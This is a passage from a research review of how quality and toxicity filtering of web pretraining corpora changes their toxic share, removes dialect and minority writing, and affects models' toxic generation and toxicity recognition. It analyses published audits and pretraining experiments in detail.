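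FineWeb excludes adult websites by address and applies rules about the form of the text, but uses no quality classifier. Its overall toxic share is almost the same as Common Crawl's (3.9% against 4.1%), but the share of toxic sexual pages is less than half as large, and the share promoting self-inflicted harm, mostly extreme dieting and suicidal ideation, is nearly twice as large. Ideological harm, which includes conspiracy theories and health disinformation, is also more common.

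Common Crawl contains many shopping pages, and Mendu and colleagues think the quality rules removed them from C4 and FineWeb, which would explain part of this shift. Removing harmless pages raises the share of everything else, including dieting advice and conspiracy theories written in ordinary prose. This matches the forecast that cleaning would remove pornographic spam but not fluent harmful text.

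However, the table does not give a relative retention, because the researchers sampled three finished corpora instead of following the same pages through a filter. FineWeb also draws on 96 snapshots of the web, so its pages differ from those in the other two corpora in age as well as in cleaning.

The labels are also imperfect. On a test set of 491 pages that two experts had labelled, 87% of the pages the prompt labelled toxic were toxic, and it found 79% of the toxic pages. It was particularly inaccurate on topical pages, which report hatred or violence without endorsing it, and FineWeb has three times as many of these as Common Crawl. If the prompt mislabelled one topical page in ten as toxic, the errors would add about 1.2 percentage points to FineWeb's toxic share and 0.4 to Common Crawl's. A gap of 0.2 points between the two corpora therefore means little. The fall in sexual pages is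 much more reliable, because the prompt was most accurate in that category.

### The missing measurement for FineWeb-Edu and DCLM

*Web Crawler Restrictions, AI Training Datasets & Political Biases* (2025) applied the FineWeb-Edu classifier to samples from each FineWeb release since 2015. On average, 8.3% of tokens reached the threshold of 3 in releases from before 2022, and 9.7% since then. FineWeb-Edu's toxic share is therefore lower than FineWeb's only if the classifier keeps less than about 9% of the toxic tokens. Nobody seems to have published the percentage of toxic tokens that this classifier or DCLM's keeps.

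The missing figure for FineWeb-Edu is how often an unsafe page earns 3 points or more, and it would be easy to calculate. *Safety Pretraining* (2025) gave safety scores to the same sample of FineWeb pages that Penedo and colleagues had used to train the educational-value classifier, so those scores could be cross-tabulated with Llama's educational ratings. This would test Llama's ratings directly, but not the errors that the smaller classifier adds when it imitates Llama.

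The closest published evidence concerns the subject matter of filtered text, not its toxicity. In *Organize the Web*, Wettig, Lo and colleagues (2025) sorted a cleaned Common Crawl corpus of 200 billion tokens into 24 topics and 24 formats, then compared the mixtures in the 29 billion tokens that each of the two filters scored highest. FineWeb-Edu's filter favoured a mixture similar to one they had tuned for MMLU, an exam-style knowledge test. The tuned mixture favours science and technology most, followed by history and health. Reproducing the filter's topic and format mixture without using its scores preserved up to 84% of its benchmark gain.

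A shift towards science and away from entertainment would probably reduce explicit sexual content. A shift towards health and history might increase other kinds of harm, because health pages include disinformation and diet advice, and history pages include some extremist writing. The topic mixture cannot show which effect is larger, or whether the filter favours the better pages within each topic.

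It is even less informative about DCLM. That filter amplifies certain formats, but models trained on data that matched only its mix of topics and formats did considerably worse than models trained on the pages it selected. Wettig and colleagues infer that the filter also uses other aspects of quality. One of these could be correlated with civility, since polite assistant answers make up much of the filter's positive training data, but nobody has tested this.

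*Measuring Fingerprints of Web-filtered Text Datasets and Fingerprint Propagation Through Training* (2024) made a coarser comparison, using GPT-4o-mini to sort samples from seven corpora into 13 themes. DCLM and FineWeb-Edu contained much less advertising than FineWeb and C4. This supports the forecast that the classifiers used to filter DCLM and FineWeb-Edu discard spam, perhaps including pornographic spam, but none of the reported differences concerns abuse or hatred.

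*Fanar* (2025), a paper on an Arabic language model, reports training an educational-value filter on Arabic pages with FineWeb-Edu's prompt and inspecting the pages that scored low, which included advertisements and adult content. This is consistent with the forecast that an educational-value filter discards pornography. But the paper gives no count, and a filter that rejects 90% of all pages will reject some pornography even if its scores are unrelated to sexual content.

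*Data, Data Everywhere* (2024) plots quality and toxicity scores for web-crawl documents. Most documents were of medium quality, and a large proportion scored below 0.3 for toxicity. The two scores are plotted separately, so the plots do not show whether the toxic documents are the low-quality ones.

*Dolma* (2024), which describes the open corpus of the same name, comes closer to a direct test of rules about the form of the text. It reports correlations between its filters over tens of millions of Common Crawl pages. The correlations were generally low, including those between its rule-based quality filters and its hate-speech filter, and the paper concludes that the filters remove different documents. These low correlations do not show that relative retention is near 1 or rule out a useful reduction in hate speech, because a correlation between two yes-or-no labels is a poor guide when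 one label is rare. If 1% of pages were hateful and the quality rules removed 30% of all pages, including every hateful one, the correlation would be only 0.15.

The scores from FineWeb-Edu's classifier depend partly on presentation. In *Is a Document Educational or Just Wikipedia-Style?*, Klimaszewski and Andruszkiewicz (2026) reformatted documents in the style of Wikipedia and scored them again. For about 7% of them, the classifier's decision would have changed from rejection to admission. They did not select the documents for toxicity, but the result makes it more plausible that a hateful essay with an encyclopedic layout would pass.

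A page that resembles a clean source is not necessarily clean. *It's All Training* (2026) used an automatic annotator to compare open corpora on several scales, including safety. FineWiki, which is made from Wikipedia, reached the top of the safety scale. Yet the Wikipedia-trained filter in Stranisci and Hardmeier's audit kept harmful sentences slightly more often than others.

### How the toxicity measure changes the answer

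Estimates of how toxic a corpus is vary widely with the measure used. The table shows the share of each corpus that each toxicity filter removes, calculated from the amount of data Longpre and colleagues had left after applying it.

| Measure | C4 | The Pile |
|---|---|---|
| Perspective score above 0.3 | 39.2% | 39.9% |
| Perspective score above 0.5 | 24.2% | 19.3% |
| Perspective score above 0.95 | 2.3% | 0.9% |
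| C4's "bad words" list | 21.4% | 29.3% |

Mendu and colleagues, using a GPT-4o prompt, found toxic material on only 2.1% of C4's pages. They describe C4 as already filtered by keyword, whereas Longpre and colleagues used a version not filtered with the word list, so part of the difference between their results reflects a difference in the text. Which corpus looks more toxic also depends on the measure. C4 is more toxic than the Pile at a Perspective threshold of 0.5 but less toxic by the word list, likely because the Pile's documents are 2.4 times as long on average and a longer document has more chances to contain a listed word.

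Some measures wrongly flag old or literary writing as toxic. Arnett, Jones and colleagues (2024), in *Toxicity of the Commons*, ran an off-the-shelf toxicity classifier on Common Corpus, a collection of public-domain text mostly from the 18th and 19th centuries. The classifier gave a score of 0.99 to both a Bible passage about which foods may be eaten and an old newspaper's account of a violent attack. The inscription on a French church bell, which the archive had transcribed in capitals with scanning errors, scored 0.97. Arnett and colleagues suspect that the classifier reacts to archaic language, capital letters and words such as "army" and "fear". Word lists also fail on old text. In one set of historical newspapers, for example, "bitch" always referred to a dog or another animal.

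They then built their own classifier, which rates texts from 0 to 3 for violence and for four kinds of discrimination. For training data, they had Llama 3.1 rate two million historical texts on a scale where an objective mention of violence or a stereotype scores 0. Generally, fewer than 5% of texts scored above 0 for each kind of discrimination. Scores above 0 were much more common for violence, partly because Llama flagged almost any description of a violent event. The measured toxicity of an old newspaper archive therefore depends heavily on whether crime reports count as toxic.

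Other measures wrongly count spam and technical text as harmful. The classifier behind *Synthetic Persona Pretraining* (2026) scored 4.7% of the documents in a corpus as harmful. The researchers checked 975 documents that it had rated severe, confirmed the rating for 2.7% and found 61% benign. Typical false positives were website registration records, search-engine spam, chemical safety sheets and source code. On a second reading, 85% of the documents with the lowest harmful score fell below the threshold for harm. If most of the 4.7% were in that group, the true harmful share would be under 1%.

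These two kinds of error push relative retention in opposite directions. In a hypothetical corpus, a quality filter keeps half of all pages, including half of the 10,000 toxic ones. Three toxicity measures each flag all 10,000 toxic pages, but two of them also flag 10,000 harmless pages.

| What the measure also flags | Survival of the harmless pages | Flagged before filtering | Flagged after filtering | Measured relative retention |
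|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | – | 10,000 | 5,000 | 1.0 |
| Spam | 5% | 20,000 | 5,500 | 0.55 |
| Old or literary prose | 90% | 20,000 | 14,000 | 1.4 |

Every row uses the same filter, which does not change the true toxic share. An auditor using the second measure would still report that quality filtering nearly halves that share, and an auditor using the third would report a 40% increase.

The third row may describe part of Stranisci and Hardmeier's result, since most of their harmful labels come from a word list that also matches ordinary journalism. It may also apply to the books in the Pile, some of which date from before 1919. But Arnett and colleagues did not test Perspective, and modern fiction explains the books' high scores for profanity and sexual content more easily than archaic prose does.

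Perspective also misses many toxic pages. On the 491 pages that experts had labelled for Mendu and colleagues, it found only 51% of the toxic ones, even after the researchers split each page into 500-character pieces and used the highest score. Perspective's training focuses on abusive comments, so the pages it misses probably include calmly written disinformation and dieting advice. If a quality filter keeps such pages more often than it keeps abuse, an audit with Perspective will understate how much harmful text survives.

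Human labels would avoid many of these errors, but toxic pages are rare, so labeling enough pages is expensive. An auditor would need to label about 26,000 random pages from each version of the corpus to have an 80% chance of detecting a rise in the share of toxic pages from 1% to 1.26%, the change implied by the OpenWebText filter. For comparison, Mendu and colleagues had two experts label 491 pages.

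## Dialect and minority writing removed by both kinds of filter

Toxicity filters and quality filters both delete harmless text, and they delete more of it from some groups of writers than from others. Toxicity classifiers often flag inoffensive writing that is in certain dialects or about minority groups, and quality classifiers give some of the same writing low scores. A filter can therefore lower a corpus's measured toxicity partly by deleting harmless text that had been misclassified as toxic.

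### How deleting harmless text lowers measured toxicity

*Detoxifying Language Models Risks Marginalizing Minority Voices* (Xu, Pathak and colleagues, 2021) gives two reasons why toxicity classifiers wrongly flag dialect and minority writing. The people who label the training examples are often unfamiliar with African American Language, a rule-governed variety of English that many Black Americans speak, and misjudge it as toxic. Many toxic comments also target minorities, so words such as "gay" and "Muslim" appear unusually often in the toxic examples, and classifiers learn to treat the words themselves as signs of toxicity.

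When friendly chat in African American Language or news about same-sex marriage is mistaken for toxic text, a quality filter that deletes it lowers the measured relative retention, even if the true toxic share stays the same. Deleting spam that is mistaken for toxic text distorts an audit in the same way, but it loses less of value.

With toxicity filters, the problem is worse if the same classifier both filters the text and measures the toxicity of what remains. Deleting every page the classifier flags brings the measured toxicity to zero, no matter how many of those pages were harmless.

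### What toxicity filters remove

Dodge, Sap and colleagues (2021), in *Documenting Large Webtext Corpora*, compared C4 with a version that had not been filtered with the "bad words" list. They used a model trained on 60 million tweets to assign each document to its most likely variety of English. The list had removed 42% of the documents in African American Language but only 6.2% of those in White-aligned English. They also grouped 100,000 removed documents by topic and found that only 31% fell into largely sexual groups, while others concerned medicine, law or politics.

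*Epistemic Injustice in Language Models* (Stranisci, Pranav and colleagues, 2026) is a newer audit of four toxicity filters, including C4's list and the Dolma corpus's classifier. Among sentences that at least one filter flagged, C4's list flagged 76.8% of those mentioning transgender people and 48.5% of those mentioning cisgender people. These percentages exclude sentences that no filter flagged, so they are not removal rates. Unlike C4's list, the HateBase word list flagged transgender mentions slightly less often than cisgender mentions.

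Two linguistics students then reviewed 500 sentences and would have kept 88.5% of those that the filters had flagged. This is not a false-positive rate, because the students weighed the harm of keeping a sentence against the harm of removing it, and the researchers deliberately included many sentences on which the automated systems disagreed. Still, the result suggests that these filters delete much text that readers would accept. Stranisci and Hardmeier also concluded that filtering out harmful text worsens the under-representation of groups vulnerable to discrimination.

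### What quality filters mark down

Gururangan, Card and colleagues (2022), in *Whose Language Counts as High Quality?*, rebuilt GPT-3's reference-similarity classifier and scored 910,000 articles from 1,410 American high-school newspapers. The newspapers are a single genre written in many places, and the researchers could match each one to census data. Articles from wealthier, more educated and more urban areas scored higher, but each effect was small. A doubling of local home values was associated with a rise of one percentage point in the average score, and all the school and neighbourhood variables together explained 14% of the variation in scores.

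Topic mattered much more. In a separate analysis of 10,000 opinion pieces, those about Donald Trump and the presidential election scored 35 points higher than those about food. Pieces containing "I", "we" or "you" scored 5 points lower than others, which could disadvantage personal testimony.

In *AboutMe*, Lucy, Gururangan and colleagues (2024) tested ten quality and language filters on 10.3 million websites, using the owners' self-descriptions. The reference-similarity classifiers acted largely as topic filters. For example, those with Reddit-linked or Wikipedia-cited pages among their positive examples favoured news sites, and several gave lower scores to sites about homes and cleaning services. Pages by people in less prestigious occupations scored slightly lower. But almost every filter favoured individuals' pages over organisations', so quality filters do not simply penalise personal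 writing. The researchers did not examine race or gender.

The most direct test of dialect is in *Data Caricatures*, which covers 16 language, toxicity and quality filters. Fourteen came from published releases, including the classifiers behind FineWeb-Edu and DCLM, and the researchers rebuilt the other two, PaLM's quality filter and the Pile's Common Crawl filter. They ran the filters on equal numbers of RedPajama-v2 documents in African American Language and in White Mainstream English, the variety associated with white Americans. The model used by Dodge and colleagues had rated each document at least 80% likely to be in its variety. Thirteen of the 16 filters gave the African American Language documents lower scores on average. Two of the three exceptions use Wikipedia as their source of good examples, so using formal text as the reference does not guarantee a lower score for the dialect.

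The number of documents a filter would remove depends on its threshold, so average scores are not enough to determine it. But the paper also counts documents labelled as African American Language in 12 corpora, and for two filters these counts can be compared before and after filtering. Here, relative retention refers to African American Language instead of toxic text.

| Filter | Share before | Share after | Relative retention |
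|---|---|---|---|
| C4's word list | 0.11% | 0.08% | 0.68 |
| FineWeb-Edu's educational-value filter | 0.03% | 0.0009% | about 0.03 |

The educational-value filter appears to remove nearly all dialect and minority writing, far more than the word list does. If a toxicity classifier wrongly flags much of that writing, FineWeb-Edu would look less toxic than FineWeb even if the filter kept insults and threats at the same rate as other text.

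### How much of the gap is dialect

These results depend on the model that labels the dialect, and that model is unreliable on web pages. Three native speakers of African American Language with training in linguistics read 1,054 of the C4 documents it had labelled. They found features of the dialect in 44.7% of documents where the model's estimate was between 50% and 60%, but in only 23% where it was 90% or more. Many of the documents without these features were lists of search terms or artists' names, such as Lil Wayne.

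The 16-filter test used only documents with a dialect estimate of at least 80%. If RedPajama-v2 resembles C4, most of these documents were not in the dialect, and a quality filter was right to reject those that were lists of search terms. The supposed dialect documents were also about a third shorter than the White Mainstream English ones, and both Gururangan and colleagues and Lucy and colleagues found that longer texts tend to score higher, so the test is only moderate evidence that the filters penalise the dialect itself. The same doubt applies to the 42% that Dodge and colleagues reported and to the figures for FineWeb-Edu, whose filter would reject lists of rappers in any dialect.

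A second test avoided the labelling problem by using transcribed conversations, tweets and hip-hop lyrics from known sources of African American Language. Eleven of the 16 filters scored the conversations higher than the other two sources, and 12 scored tweets higher than lyrics, so scores varied with genre within the dialect. But the test included no matching conversations, tweets or lyrics in White Mainstream English, so it also cannot show whether the filters penalise the dialect itself.

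The native speakers also judged the text that remained in C4 after filtering with the word list. They thought 51% of the documents with features of the dialect were unlikely to be by a native speaker. Most of those did not seem to be written by a human, and others were companies' social-media posts imitating the dialect. The native speakers rated 28.9% of the documents as inappropriate for a language model to generate and 24.5% as reinforcing stereotypes. Both rates were higher without the word list, so the list did remove some of the text it was meant to remove. However, the judges barely agreed on what was appropriate, and their agreement on stereotypes was no better than chance, so these two figures reflect individual opinions.

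### What happens to models

Xu and colleagues tested four ways of making GPT-2 less toxic without changing its pretraining data. The methods were further training on non-toxic comments, two ways of steering the model while it writes, and discarding its most toxic outputs. With one of the steering methods, PPLM, perplexity rose by a factor of 2.1 on harmless tweets in White-aligned English and by a factor of 4.3 on harmless tweets that mentioned minority groups. Perplexity also rose disproportionately on tweets in African American Language. These tweets were versions of the White-aligned ones, so a difference in content cannot easily explain the gap.

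In *Challenges in Detoxifying Language Models*, Welbl, Glaese and colleagues (2021) trained 1.4-billion-parameter models on C4 after removing documents with Perspective toxicity scores above 0.2, 0.1 or 0.05. The strictest filter kept 22% of documents and cut the probability of toxicity on toxic prompts from 0.87 to 0.41. Human raters also judged the filtered models' continuations less toxic.

The filtered models also became worse at predicting text, and more so for some kinds of text than others. The unfiltered model predicted Wikipedia sentences about male and female actors equally well, but the filtered models did worse on those about women. Their errors also grew more on sentences about Hispanic Americans than on those about European Americans, and more on tweets in African American Language than on White-aligned ones.

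Welbl and colleagues also provide evidence on the confound by having both people and Perspective rate continuations of tweets in both dialects. The toxicity probability is the automatic measure, and the human score is the average share of raters who called a continuation toxic.

| Model | Dialect of prompt | Toxicity probability | Human score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unfiltered | African American Language | 0.72 | 0.11 |
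| Unfiltered | White-aligned English | 0.59 | 0.10 |
| Strictest filter | African American Language | 0.22 | 0.02 |
| Strictest filter | White-aligned English | 0.14 | 0.04 |

Perspective's toxicity scores differed clearly between the dialects. The human ratings did not, but the raters judged only 100 continuations in each row. A filter could therefore lower a model's automatic toxicity score just by making it write less African American Language, without making it any less hostile.

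Perspective's errors can also make filtering look less effective than it is. After strong filtering, human raters disagreed with most of the very high Perspective scores that remained. Of the strictest model's continuations that scored above 0.5, 30.2% contained the word "gay". Perspective therefore overstated how toxic the filtered models still were. Only human ratings can show whether this error or the opposite one is larger in a given experiment.

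### What the lost text could teach about toxicity

To recognise toxicity, a model needs examples of harmless uses of offensive words as well as hostile ones. People who describe abuse repeat what their abusers said, and members of a group may use a reclaimed slur among themselves as a sign of friendship. People who challenge hate speech often quote it. *NLP Systems That Can't Tell Use from Mention Censor Counterspeech* (2024) shows that systems misclassify such replies when they confuse using harmful language with quoting it, and that teaching them the distinction helps.

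A word list deletes hostile and harmless uses of a slur alike, so the model sees little of either. A quality filter may keep a fluent hateful essay while rejecting a chatty or badly edited account of abuse. For example, if a slur appears on 600 hostile pages and 400 harmless ones, and a quality filter keeps 60% of the hostile pages and 20% of the harmless ones, the hostile share of pages containing the slur rises from 60% to 82%. A model trained on the remaining pages is more likely to treat the word itself as proof of hostility, a mistake that toxicity classifiers already make.

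Some evidence suggests that dialect and minority writing is at risk of being filtered out. The students in the audit by Stranisci and colleagues wanted to keep 16 sentences as first-person testimony and remove 14 as hate speech or discrimination. Dodge and colleagues found that C4's blocklist was especially likely to remove documents mentioning sexual orientation. In a sample of 50 removed documents, 36% of those mentioning "gay" and 22% of those mentioning "lesbian" were not offensive or sexual. Stranisci and colleagues also cite *Harmful Speech Detection by Language Models Exhibits Gender-Queer Dialect Bias* (2024) for the finding that detection systems perform worst on text by the communities they are supposed to protect. That finding concerns existing systems and does not show that filtering caused the problem.

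No published experiment appears to test whether losing these harmless examples makes models worse at recognizing toxicity. Welbl and colleagues came closest. They trained a small toxicity classifier on the internal activations of their models, and its F1 score was 0.73 for the most strictly filtered model, compared with 0.78 for the unfiltered one. But they did not report results by dialect or group, and the filter had removed both toxic and harmless text, so either loss could explain the drop.

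A direct test would train two models on the same filtered corpus, but with testimony, counterspeech and reclaimed slurs restored for one of them. If the harmless examples matter, that model should mislabel less minority writing as abuse without missing more real abuse. Research on this question has moved slowly. *Reflections and New Directions for Human-Centered Large Language Models* (2026), a review, still cites work from 2019 to 2022 as its evidence that filters favour some groups' writing over others'.

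## Pretraining experiments with quality filters and toxicity filters

Auditing filtered text cannot show how a model trained on it will behave, so researchers need to compare models that differ only in how their training text was filtered. Longpre and colleagues appear to be the only ones who have done this with both quality and toxicity filters and measured both toxic generation and toxicity recognition. Their toxicity filters lowered both measures. Their quality filters mostly raised them, though the evidence for an increase in toxic generation is weak.

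### How the models were trained and tested

The researchers trained 28 models of 1.5 billion parameters from scratch, some to study the age and sources of training text instead of filtering. To filter for quality, they applied Google's reference-similarity classifier to C4 at four thresholds. To filter for toxicity, they removed documents from C4 and the Pile with Perspective scores above one of five thresholds, from 0.95 down to 0.3. They also tried C4's word list and two inverse filters, which removed the documents rated highest in quality or those with the lowest toxicity scores.

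Every model trained on about 185 billion tokens (88,064 steps on batches of 4,096 passages of up to 512 tokens), whatever the size of its corpus. Unfiltered C4 has 226 billion tokens, according to the version of the paper published in 2024, so the baseline model saw about four-fifths of it once. The strictest quality filter left 103 billion tokens, so its model went through them about 1.8 times. Stricter filters therefore changed both the mixture of text and the amount of repetition.

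The researchers measured toxic generation without fine-tuning the models. One measure was the toxicity probability from RealToxicityPrompts, the share of prompts with at least one toxic continuation in 25 attempts. A second test, which PaLM's developers had designed to look for bias, used prompts that mention a gender, race or religion. The researchers generated 50 responses per prompt with each model and measured the share that were toxic.

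The researchers fine-tuned the models for 10,000 steps before measuring toxicity recognition on four test sets: Social Bias Frames (which covers offensive stereotypes), ToxiGen, and the third and fourth rounds of DynaHate. The generation results come from the same models before fine-tuning.

### Results on C4

The table shows each model's percentage change from a model trained on unfiltered C4. The recognition column averages the four test sets, and the toxic generation column averages the three tests (toxic prompts, non-toxic prompts and the bias test). The last column averages question-answering tasks unrelated to toxicity.

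| Filter | Text kept | Recognition | Toxic generation | Question answering |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxicity, 0.95 | 98% | −0.7 | 0.0 | +0.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.9 | 95% | −0.9 | −9.0 | −0.7 |
| Toxicity, 0.7 | 86% | −1.6 | −23.8 | −1.2 |
| Toxicity, 0.5 | 76% | −1.8 | −35.0 | −2.0 |
| Toxicity, 0.3 | 61% | −5.2 | −52.1 | −2.7 |
| C4's word list | 79% | −1.8 | −25.6 | – |
| Inverse toxicity | 92% | +1.4 | +15.6 | +1.7 |
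| Quality, 0.975 | 91% | −0.1 | +7.3 | +2.5 |
| Quality, 0.95 | 84% | +1.1 | +10.4 | +1.0 |
| Quality, 0.9 | 73% | +1.2 | +11.1 | +1.2 |
| Quality, 0.7 | 46% | +1.8 | +9.6 | +0.7 |
| Inverse quality | 73% | −0.9 | +9.7 | −3.1 |

The trade-off people cite the paper for occurred with the toxicity filters. Stricter filters made the models generate less toxic text but also made them worse at recognising it. At the strictest threshold, the share of non-toxic prompts that led to at least one toxic continuation fell from 41.8% to 19.8%.

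Most of the loss in recognition on C4 came at the last step, when lowering the threshold from 0.5 to 0.3 removed another 15% of the dataset and increased the loss from 1.8% to 5.2%. The documents removed at this step were in the borderline range and probably included many harmless uses of offensive words, from which a model could learn to tell quotation from abuse. But this is one run, and on the Pile the same step increased the loss only from 1.6% to 2.7%.

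The strictest quality filter removed more of C4 than the strictest toxicity filter did, yet it improved toxicity recognition. A shortage of text therefore does not explain why recognition fell after toxicity filtering.

The inverse toxicity filter removed only the 8% of C4 with the lowest toxicity scores. If that text contained nothing toxic, removing it raised the toxic share of the corpus by a factor of 1/0.92, or about 9%. Toxic generation rose by 15.6%, which suggests that it does not simply rise in proportion to the toxic share. Longpre and colleagues recommend inverse toxicity filters to developers who want models that recognize toxicity well. But in their table, the strictest quality filter improved recognition slightly more and raised toxic generation less, which is a reason to hesitate over that recommendation.

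### How the quality result came to be misreported

The quality filters improved models' ability to identify toxicity at three of the four thresholds and left it almost unchanged at the mildest. The caption of the full table of quality-filter results wrongly describes this ability as decreasing, which contradicts both the table's figures and the caption of the paper's chart of the same data. The published version has the same error.

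The abstract may add to the confusion because it describes a different trade-off, between benchmark performance and the risk of toxic generation. That trade-off holds broadly for both kinds of filter, since quality filters raised both question-answering scores and toxic generation, while toxicity filters lowered both.

A conference poster by the same researchers attributes models' reduced ability to recognize toxic text to toxicity filtering alone. *When Bad Data Leads to Good Models* (2025), whose experiments add toxic text to the pretraining data, cites the finding the same way.

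The inverse quality filter, which removes the highest-quality text, made models worse at recognising toxicity and more likely to generate it, so toxicity recognition and toxic generation do not always increase or decrease together. Removing either the highest-quality or the lowest-quality text raised toxic generation by about 10%.

### How strong the quality result is

The 9.6% rise in toxic generation under the strictest quality filter is an average of three changes of very different sizes. The table lists them along with the four recognition tests. It includes two sets of baseline figures because the paper reports different results for the unfiltered C4 model beside the quality filters and beside the toxicity filters. The changes are calculated from the rounded figures.

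| Test | Quality filter, 0.7 | Baseline beside quality filters | Change | Baseline beside toxicity filters | Change |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Toxic prompts | 86.5 | 84.1 | +2.9% | 84.6 | +2.2% |
| Non-toxic prompts | 44.7 | 41.8 | +6.9% | 41.8 | +6.9% |
| Bias test | 4.0 ± 0.8 | 3.4 ± 0.6 | +17.6% | 3.9 ± 0.7 | +2.6% |
| Social Bias Frames | 93.3 | 93.1 | +0.2% | 91.2 | +2.3% |
| ToxiGen | 91.4 | 91.0 | +0.4% | 91.1 | +0.3% |
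| DynaHate, round 3 | 89.9 | 87.4 | +2.9% | 89.0 | +1.0% |
| DynaHate, round 4 | 86.6 | 83.5 | +3.7% | 84.2 | +2.9% |

About two-thirds of the rise in toxic generation comes from the bias test, where the confidence intervals overlap. The difference could still be real, but the evidence for it is weak. If the two measurements are independent, chance alone would produce a gap at least this large about a quarter of the time. The intervals also leave out variation between training runs, because Longpre and colleagues trained each model only once. They acknowledge this limitation and attribute it to the cost of pretraining.

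The average rise in toxic generation is about 3.9% when measured against the other baseline, instead of 9.6%. The comparison is imperfect because the researchers may have run the two sets of tests at different times with different versions of Perspective. Still, the two baseline measurements should agree, and they differ by an amount similar to the effect.

The averaging makes the bias test look more dominant than it is. With 25 attempts per prompt, the RealToxicityPrompts measure is already close to its ceiling on toxic prompts, so it rises little when the model becomes more toxic. If each continuation had the same chance of being toxic, the rise from 84.1% to 86.5% would mean that chance rose from 7.1% to 7.7%. On non-toxic prompts, it would rise from 2.1% to 2.3%. Both are relative increases of about 9%, closer to the bias test's 17.6% than the raw figures suggest.

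The direction is also consistent. All five models trained with a quality filter or its inverse scored above the baseline on all three generation tests. However, these 15 comparisons aren't independent, because they all use the same baseline. If the baseline model happened to be unusually inoffensive, all five would look worse. If the effect were real, one might also expect toxic generation to rise steadily with filter strictness, but the four thresholds gave +7.3, +10.4, +11.1 and +9.6.

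The improvement in recognition is small but slightly more robust. It grew with each stricter threshold, and the strictest filter improved recognition by 1.8% against the first baseline and 1.6% against the second. But the source of the gain depends on the baseline. About nine-tenths of the 1.8% comes from DynaHate, while much of the 1.6% comes from Social Bias Frames, where the two baseline scores differ by 1.9 points.

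The toxicity-filter results are stronger evidence. The strictest filter cut the bias-test rate from 3.9 ± 0.7 to 1.2 ± 0.3, and those intervals are far apart. On C4, each threshold below 0.95 reduced toxic generation more than the one before. The quality experiment gives good reason to doubt that filtering with this classifier makes models less toxic, but only weak evidence that it makes them more toxic.

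### Removing books, web text and Wikipedia

In a separate experiment, Longpre and colleagues divided the Pile into nine kinds of source and, for each kind, trained a model without it. They did not apply the quality filter, but the results are relevant to why the filter might raise toxic generation, because it favours text resembling Wikipedia and books.

| Source removed | Share of the Pile | Recognition | Toxic generation | Question answering |
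|---|---|---|---|---|
| Books | 6.9% | −1.3 | −6.2 | −2.7 |
| Pages linked from Reddit | 6.9% | −1.5 | −5.2 | −1.4 |
| Common Crawl | 26.9% | −1.9 | −2.1 | −4.8 |
| Wikipedia | 2.1% | −0.4 | +4.2 | −0.3 |
| Code and mathematics | 19.1% | +0.2 | +0.6 | −0.1 |

Removing books lowered toxic generation more than removing Common Crawl did, although Common Crawl makes up about four times as much of the corpus. This fits the audit finding that books are the Pile's most toxic source. Removing code and mathematics changed little, so the effects depend on the kind of text removed, not just the amount.

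Wikipedia is the only source whose removal noticeably raised toxic generation. It makes up so little of the Pile that a 4.2% increase seems surprisingly large. The two C4 baselines differ by about 4.5% on the same score, so this result and the two reductions of 5% to 6% are all close to the noise level.

Other evidence links Wikipedia to less toxic output. *Metadata Conditioning Accelerates Language Model Pre-training* (2025) sampled 4,096 passages from each model with and without the address en.wikipedia.org as a prompt, and scored them with Detoxify, an open-source toxicity classifier. The address lowered the average toxicity score, even for a model with ordinary pretraining. The experiment changed the prompt, not the training data, so it shows only that models associate Wikipedia with inoffensive text.

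### Why a quality filter might raise toxic generation

If the rise in toxic generation is real, the simplest explanation is that the quality filter raises the toxic share of the corpus by favoring edited prose, including fiction with profanity and sex. The effect of removing books from the Pile is consistent with this. The result of the inverse quality filter seems inconsistent at first sight, because removing the best-scoring text should have lowered toxic generation if that text was the most toxic.

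The two results can be reconciled if the most toxic text lies in the middle of the quality range. Suppose that a model's toxic generation is proportional to the average toxicity of its training text, and set the average for unfiltered C4 at 1. The inverse filter kept 73.3% of the text, and its model scored 1.097. The 26.7% that it removed must then have had an average toxicity of

(1 − 0.733 × 1.097) / 0.267 ≈ 0.7

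The same arithmetic gives a figure for each slice between two thresholds.

| Quality score (0 is best) | Share of C4 | Implied toxicity |
|---|---|---|
| Below 0.5 | 26.7% | 0.7 |
| 0.5 to 0.7 | 18.9% | 1.6 |
| 0.7 to 0.9 | 27.7% | 1.1 |
| 0.9 to 0.95 | 10.6% | 1.1 |
| 0.95 to 0.975 | 6.7% | 0.7 |
| Above 0.975 | 9.4% | 0.3 |

Toxicity could plausibly peak in text of middling quality. The worst text would be mostly advertising and boilerplate, which are inoffensive, and the best would be encyclopedic. Opinion, gossip and amateur fiction would fall in between. This pattern would also explain why the high-quality and low-quality halves of a corpus can have similar average toxicity. But all the noise in the generation scores carries over to these figures. With the second baseline, the implied toxicity of the slice between 0.5 and 0.7 falls to about 1.3.

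Nobody appears to have tested this explanation, although a test would not require training a model. A researcher could score a sample from each slice for toxicity, using a rebuilt version of Google's classifier if the original is unavailable.

Another possible explanation is the choice of prompts. RealToxicityPrompts takes its prompts from OpenWebText, which contains much edited prose. A model trained on similar prose might follow such prompts more faithfully, including offensive ones, even if its corpus were no more toxic. Two results count against this. Scores on the bias test, which uses templates, rose at least as much, and so did toxic generation under the inverse filter, which removed the most book-like and encyclopedic text. Comparing the models on prompts from comment threads would test this explanation fairly, but Longpre and colleagues did not do so.

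Repetition is a weaker explanation for the rise in toxic generation. The model trained with the strictest quality filter went through its corpus 1.8 times, which could strengthen its memorization of toxic passages. But the mildest filter left 205 billion tokens, so many that its model did not complete a single pass, and toxic generation still rose by 7.3%.

### What filtering did to other abilities

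Quality filtering improved average question-answering performance at every threshold, most of all at the mildest. The gains by domain did not match the classifier's quality scores. At the mildest threshold, performance rose by 6.4% on academic questions and 6.1% on biomedical ones, even though academic and biomedical text scores poorly. Books score well, but performance on questions about them fell by 2.2% at the mildest threshold and 6.7% at the strictest. The books category contains only one dataset, NarrativeQA. The version of the paper published in 2024 leaves it out of the averages, which raises the quality-filter gains by about 0.2 points.

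Toxicity filtering lowered question-answering performance by up to 2.7%. The published version's summary table gives that figure for the threshold of 0.5, but its full results show a 2.1% drop at 0.5 and a 2.7% drop at 0.3. The poster repeats the error. Longpre and colleagues suggest that the loss may come from having less text, but the quality filters removed at least as much text and still raised performance.

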